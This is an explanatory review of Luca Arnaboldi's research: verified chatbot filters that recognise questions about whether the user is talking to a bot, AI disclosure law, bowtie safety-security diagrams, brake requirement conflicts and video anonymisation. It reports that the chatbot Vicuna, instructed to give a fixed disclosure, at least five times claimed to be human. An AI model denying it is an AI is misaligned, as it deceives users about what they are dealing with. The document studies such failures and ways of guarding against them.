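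Casadio and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to training on boxes that reflect meaning, but their results only partly support this. On the robot word-change boxes, a classifier trained on plain cubes with ε = 0.05 reached 41.93%, most of the way to the 45.12% reached by training on boxes that reflect meaning. On the medical sentence boxes, plain cubes reached only 66.22%, so training on boxes that reflect meaning did make a large difference there.

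In a later experiment, the team combined typos and word changes with rewrites by Vicuna, an open chatbot model, and counted only the rephrasings that fell inside verified boxes. They also dropped rewrites whose embeddings differed too much in direction from the original's. With the best classifier, Marabou verified 21.89% of the boxes for the robot question, and those boxes contained 21.65% of the 44,013 rephrasings. For the medical questions, it verified 73.47% of the boxes, and those contained 70.6% of the 15,530 rephrasings. Without adversarial training or filtering, both percentages for the robot question were below 3%.

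These are the most useful results in the paper because they show how many rephrasings the classifier is proven to recognise. For nearly four in five rephrased robot questions, there is no such proof. Casadio and colleagues still call the result a robust filter because the dataset contains many differently worded versions of the same question. I think "robust" better describes the classifier's performance in ordinary testing, where it recognised about 94% of rephrased robot questions, which is a good result but not a proof.

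### When the wrong sentence is in the box

If the embedding model places an unrelated sentence inside a verified box, the proof also covers that sentence, so the classifier is guaranteed to label it a robot question. Casadio and colleagues measure this with the embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class.

They found few cases. The worst result for robot questions was 3 boxes out of 3,400, or 0.09%, and there were none for medical questions. Marabou verified roughly 740 of the 3,400 boxes, and the rate among those was still low, at about 0.4%. One of the stray sentences was "You a chump", a variation on "Are you a chump?" The test could find errors only among variations on known sentences, so it puts no upper limit on errors in general.

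The rephrasings are another source of error. Two people checked 290 of them against their originals. For Vicuna's rewrites of sentences from the robot dataset, they judged that the original label still applied in only 78% and 70% of cases. Vicuna also turned the medical query "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" Filtering removes some bad rewrites, but it relies on the same kind of embedding model whose mistakes it is meant to catch. Nobody can check a 30-dimensional box by listing the sentences inside it, as a car engineer can check a Vehicle specification by reading it.

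### What a proof would establish

Even a complete set of proofs would establish only that a small classifier recognises the question whenever its embedding falls inside the boxes, not that a generative model answers truthfully. Casadio and colleagues propose placing the classifier in front of the chatbot as a filter. When it detects a robot question, it would send the user to a simple rule-based system that gives a fixed answer. The guarantee to the user then also depends on the embedding model, the redirection and the fixed answer working.

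The alternative is to instruct the chatbot itself. The team told Vicuna to reply with a set sentence whenever someone asked about its nature, but it did so unreliably, and at least five times it replied that it was human. Vicuna was an early open model, so this is poor evidence about the chatbots of 2026, but the filter has the advantage that its behaviour does not depend on which chatbot it is used with.

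For sentences inside the boxes, however, a program could work without the classifier or the proof. It could embed the user's sentence, check whether it falls in any of the boxes, and give the fixed answer if it does. Casadio and colleagues mention using the verified regions alone, but prefer to combine them with the classifier because it can also catch questions outside them, though without a guarantee.

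### Disclosure law and "best-effort compliance"

The papers cite a 2018 California law on bots and the then-proposed EU AI Act as reasons for the work. Adam Green's article for the University of Birmingham, *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, instead starts with Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since 2020, which he says requires that people be able to identify content that software has produced automatically. He adds that Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that the people interacting with them know they are dealing with an AI. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 was to apply from 2 August 2026.

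As Green describes them, neither duty is specifically about answering a question. A clear notice at the start of every chat might satisfy Article 50 without any classifier. Recognising the question matters more when a user has missed the notice, or when a chatbot might otherwise deny being one.

According to Green, Arnaboldi and his collaborators could not prove that the system would respond correctly in every case, but the lawyers they worked with thought one could argue that the analysis counted as best-effort compliance and so satisfied the requirement. A company could plausibly make this argument, since careful testing and partial proofs are evidence that it took the duty seriously. But Green names no lawyer and cites no court or regulator that has accepted the argument, and whether best efforts are enough depends on the wording of the particular law.

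A verification rate would also make a poor legal standard, because the developer chooses the regions. With the tiny cubes, a company could report that it had verified 88.67% of its regions while covering fewer than 2% of the rephrasings. A regulator would at least need to know how many realistic questions the verified regions cover, who wrote those questions, and what the chatbot does with the rest.

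## Birmingham: safety and security of cars, and his public views

Arnaboldi moved from Edinburgh to the University of Birmingham around the first half of 2023. The programme of a conference run by SIGPLAN (2023), an association of programming-language researchers, lists him at Edinburgh for a talk on 17 January. According to a footnote in the chatbot software paper by Casadio and colleagues, first released in May 2023, much of the work dated from his time at Edinburgh, so he had probably left by the middle of the year. Conference programmes often list the affiliation an author gave months earlier, so he may have moved slightly before January.

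At Birmingham he leads the master's module on forensics, malware and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points). He had previously taught secure programming at Edinburgh, which he described in *Current News* as a three-month, part-time job, and won an Informatics Staff Award for the course in June 2022. On his *Teaching* page he quotes a student who called it the best course in the department, though lecturers choose which comments appear on such pages. In early 2025 he led a project to build a cyber security escape room for students, which he and eleven co-authors described in a paper in January 2026.

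Arnaboldi's recent projects are mostly about cars and AI, although his University of Birmingham profile emphasises the automated verification of security protocols, the subject of MetaCP. The university's *Luca Arnaboldi* page lists him as leader of an EPSRC-funded project on an AI-powered knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, for the automotive industry. The project ran from August 2024 to December 2025. A publication list, also titled *Luca Arnaboldi*, includes a July 2025 preprint about backdoors in image classifiers.

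### Two analyses of the same car

Carmakers normally analyse the risks of a new system twice. ISO 26262, the international standard for failures in a car's electrical and electronic systems, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazard on three scales: how badly it could hurt someone, how much of the time the car is in a situation where it matters, and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D, or no level if ordinary quality control is enough. A total loss of braking at motorway speed gets the worst rating on all three scales, which makes it level D and requires the strictest development and testing. A hazard that is just as severe and uncontrollable but matters in less than 1% of driving time would typically be level B.

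ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks and requires a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which engineers work out what an attacker could damage, how much harm would follow and which attack routes could cause it. They then rate how feasible each route is. One method in the standard bases this rating on the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need.

Each analysis produces requirements, and the same car has to meet them all.

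### The Facebook outage as a bowtie

Arnaboldi was still at Edinburgh when he and David Aspinall, a professor there, tried to show accidents and attacks in a single bowtie diagram. A bowtie diagram has a dangerous event in the centre, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Barriers mark what could stop one event from leading to the next. AISEC funded the work, and Arnaboldi and Aspinall credit Ewen Denney, who has published on safety arguments for aviation, with suggesting bowties.

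Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, use the Facebook outage of 4 October 2021 as their example rather than a car. Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram were unavailable for about six hours. The event at the knot of the bowtie is the loss of the company's DNS servers, which translate a site's name into the numerical address where computers can find it.

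On the left, gates combine the causes. An OR gate passes a failure on if any of its inputs has occurred, and an AND gate does so only if all of them have. An INHIBIT gate joins a cause to a barrier and passes the failure on only if the cause occurs and the barrier does not. Writing 1 for "occurs" and 0 for "does not", its output is cause × (1 − barrier). The accidental route to the outage is then:

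(faulty update INHIBIT update check) AND (DNS cannot find its own address INHIBIT DNS check)

An engineer sent out a faulty update and the checking software missed it, so the first bracket gives 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If the check had worked, the bracket would have given 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 and, because of the AND gate, the servers would have stayed up.

The second bracket fits the story less well. Arnaboldi and Aspinall describe the DNS check as a safety procedure that removed the servers from the internet when they could not find their own address. Facebook went offline because this procedure ran. But the formula treats the procedure as a barrier, so in the model the outage happens only if the procedure does not run.

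An attacker could also bring the servers down, and for this Arnaboldi and Aspinall borrowed a diagram of an attack on a generic server from an earlier paper. They then joined the accident to the attack in four ways, following categories that earlier researchers had used:

| Relationship | In the example | How the diagram shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Either an attack or a faulty update takes the servers down | An OR gate joins the two sets of causes |
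| Conditional dependency | The DNS fails because an attacker has changed its settings | The attack replaces one cause of the accident |
| Reinforcement | Disabling remote login to stop an attacker also stops an engineer from sending the faulty update | The security response becomes a barrier against the accident |
| Antagonism | Disabling remote login also stops engineers from repairing the servers | The team can choose one response or the other, but not both |

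The last two rows involve the same action, disabling remote login, which helps before the outage and does harm afterwards. An analyst who studied only the causes would miss the harm, which is a good reason to include the right-hand side of the bowtie.

Arnaboldi and Aspinall say that this conflict happened, and that a security response locked out the engineers who could have repaired the servers remotely. But in Facebook's own account, which they cite, Santosh Janardhan writes that the original error, not a security response, cut the network the engineers would have used. Strict physical security then slowed them down when they reached the data centres in person.

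Arnaboldi and Aspinall built the diagram after the event, when they already knew which connections mattered. An analyst working in advance would have to notice that remote login appears in both the attack and the repair, because the method does not infer such links. The method also leaves out probabilities. *Visualizing cyber security risks with bow-tie diagrams* (Bernsmed, Frøystad and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a way to calculate risk from the likelihood of a threat and its consequences. Arnaboldi and Aspinall added exact rules for joining the diagrams. They hoped software could eventually apply these rules, and they also wanted to try a larger case.

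### Brakes that have to be both safe and secure

Three years later, *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls* (2025) applied the question to car brakes. Arnaboldi was first and corresponding author, and he wrote it with Aspinall, Christina Kolb and Saša Radomirović. The paper starts from the fact that companies often carry out HARA and TARA separately, which can lead to security features that compromise safety or to a set of requirements that no system could satisfy.

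Suppose, for example, that the HARA requires the brakes to respond within 10 milliseconds of a pedal signal, and the TARA requires the brake controller to check a cryptographic code that proves the signal is genuine. If the brakes take 7 milliseconds to respond and the check adds 5, the total is 12 milliseconds and the car cannot meet both requirements, yet each team could approve its own requirement without noticing the conflict.

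The check could also help with safety by catching signals corrupted by electrical interference. But the teams would still have to agree on how the car should respond to a suspicious signal, because ignoring it would be sensible if an attacker sent it but dangerous if the driver was actually pressing the pedal.

Arnaboldi and his co-authors use a small logical framework to classify several kinds of interaction, and they consider whether a system still meets its requirements after it changes. In the example, a chip that did the check in 2 milliseconds would remove the conflict, and a later update that slowed the check could bring it back. The classification generalises an older idea from software engineering, feature interaction, in which two features work correctly alone but not together. The researchers suggest that even teams that use no formal methods look for interactions whenever they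 revise a design.

In his 2026 interview with Arnaboldi for the University of Birmingham, Green makes the stronger claim that Arnaboldi contributed a formal proof that safety and security must be engineered together if a system is to be dependable. Green does not name the proof. The braking paper is the closest match among Arnaboldi's publications, but its abstract describes a classification and "ideas" and mentions no such theorem. One pair of requirements like those in the brake example would prove that separate engineering can fail, but not that it must, since two teams working separately could happen to choose requirements that fit together.

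### Blurring faces in car video

Companies use video from cars to train self-driving systems, but the footage shows passers-by and number plates. *WIP: Blurred Lines* (Vinod and Arnaboldi, 2025) presents a tool that finds and blurs both, so that companies can share the video under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Rithwik Vinod, also at Birmingham, was first author. The tool offers five detection methods and several ways to blur. An industrial partner supplied real footage for the tests. Vinod and Arnaboldi report nearly 100% accuracy and say that industry has already adapted the tool.

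A tool that blurs nearly every face can still leave people identifiable in a video. Ten minutes at 30 frames a second is 18,000 frames. If a face appears in every frame and the tool misses 1% of them, 180 frames show the face clearly, and one is enough to identify someone. A company would therefore need to know how many people there are whose faces remain visible in at least one frame. Even perfect blurring might not make a video anonymous, because a person's clothes and front door can also identify them.

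### Does an attack have a probability?

In the 2026 interview, Arnaboldi argues that safety and security should not be separate disciplines. He gives the example of a rock on the road. He says he cannot calculate the probability that an attacker will decide to put it there, but once it is there, the effect on the car is the same as if it had got there by accident. He therefore considers it a mistake to have a safety team and a security team that do not talk to each other.

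He is mostly right that the probability is missing. The feasibility rating in a TARA describes how hard an attack would be, but gives little indication of whether anyone will try it. Engineers can still use the rating to rank attacks and decide which to deal with first, so they can manage without the probability.

Some researchers do model the combined risk. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) does so for connected and automated vehicles with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car has a 1% chance of a safety fault on a given trip and a 2% chance of an attack. If the two are independent, both happen on 0.02% of trips. If faults occur only during attacks, both happen on 1% of trips. A copula can describe either case and those in between, but someone still has to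 estimate the chance of an attack. Insurers can do this for car theft from past claims, but there are none for a new kind of attack on a steering system.

But the contrast with safety is weaker than he suggests. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but not for software bugs, whose probability, like that of attacks, is very hard to calculate. Instead, it prescribes how carefully to develop and test the software. Engineers can treat attacks in much the same way. Arnaboldi's doctoral work also did not need the probability of an attack, because it looked for the most damaging one.

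The rock example also leaves out how attacks differ from accidental failures. Carmakers fit a second sensor because two are unlikely to fail together. If each fails on one trip in 1,000, independently of the other, both fail on one trip in a million. An attacker can fool both on purpose, and may be able to do so in every car of the same model on the same day. A safety analysis that assumes independent failures would badly underestimate this risk, which is a better argument for joint analysis of safety and security than the rock example.

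Green attributes the separation of the two teams to organisational habit more than logic, but carmakers also have practical reasons for it. The two kinds of work require different skills and move at different speeds. A safety team gathers evidence about a design that should stay fixed, while a security team may need to patch a flaw within days of learning about it. If every patch had to wait for a new safety assessment, cars would stay vulnerable for longer. Separate teams can also challenge each other's assumptions.

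But a security patch changes the design that the safety evidence describes. A security team that adds 5 milliseconds to the braking time has made a safety decision, even if unknowingly. The safety and security teams therefore have a reason to share their results, as both standards already call for, but they can do so without merging. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) proposes a similar plan, in which software would help find conflicts and synergies and engineers from both sides would decide how to handle them. Arnaboldi's complaint that the teams do not talk is therefore easier to defend than his broader view that the disciplines should not be separate.

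### From guaranteed safety to surviving failure

Arnaboldi's public position has changed since his first year at Edinburgh. On 6 April 2021, according to Heriot-Watt University's *The Conversation Article*, he, Komendantskaya and Daggitt published an article on self-driving cars for general readers. They were working on rules, inspired by the highway code, that would help a car make the safest decision in every conceivable scenario. In the version reprinted as Robohub's *Perfecting self-driving cars*, they called proving that the rules worked "the final roadblock" to trustworthy self-driving cars. They pointed out that a car that stops for a pedestrian 99% of the time would please researchers in a lab but kill people on real roads.

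The word "final" was too optimistic. A proof needs a precise rule, and the article itself explained that precise rules are hard to write because they sometimes conflict, so a car may have to break one, and lawyers and policymakers would have to help decide which. Rules for perception are even harder to write. The same group's later proof about a self-steering car worked because its sensor reported a distance in metres, but nobody has a comparable formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

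By 2026 Arnaboldi was making this point himself. He told Green that without a written specification, he has no way to check an AI system's output. This is true of proof but too strong for testing. In Green's opening example, a car reads a 30 mph sign as 70 because of dust on the lens, and anyone who can see the sign knows that the output is wrong. But a tester without a specification cannot rule out the same mistake on all the signs that nobody has checked.

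Green adds that the risk frameworks carmakers rely on fail to capture such errors. This is a fair criticism of ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434, but since 2022 another standard, ISO 21448, has covered hazards that arise without any fault, when a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the conditions.

Arnaboldi's answer in 2026 is dependability, a system's ability to keep providing a service people can trust even when parts fail or come under attack. He says engineers should assume that software will break and that some attacks will succeed, and work out how to keep things running when that happens. A car whose camera is no longer reliable might slow down, use its other sensors and pull over.

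This is a more realistic aim than perfect decisions, but it still needs specifications, because somebody has to define when the car should stop relying on the camera and what counts as a safe place to stop. The fallback also gives attackers a new target. If dazzling a camera makes a car pull over, someone could do this to stop traffic on a whole street.

He also told Green that "the real world doesn't care about your proofs" and that researchers need to find actual attacks or failures. Green's own evidence for this includes a 2024 hacking contest where a team broke into a Tesla control unit in under 30 seconds. Contestants prepare their attacks in advance, so the time is a poor measure of how hard the work was, but the break-in shows that a car already on sale had a flaw its maker had missed.

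Some of the change since 2021 may come from the format, because he wrote the earlier article with two verification specialists and gave the later interview alone.

Outside his work on cars, Arnaboldi was one of the academics who contributed to the Responsible AI Framework from Business in the Community, a British organisation that promotes responsible business. The framework, which Deloitte and Verizon Business supported, gives companies practical guidance on how AI affects jobs and skills, diversity, health and the environment. Green does not say which parts Arnaboldi worked on. He also co-wrote *Garbage in, toxic data out* (2022), which examines the ethical, legal and safety concerns at each stage of an AI system's life and proposes an impact statement to address them. Arnaboldi does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risk from AI or on AI alignment.
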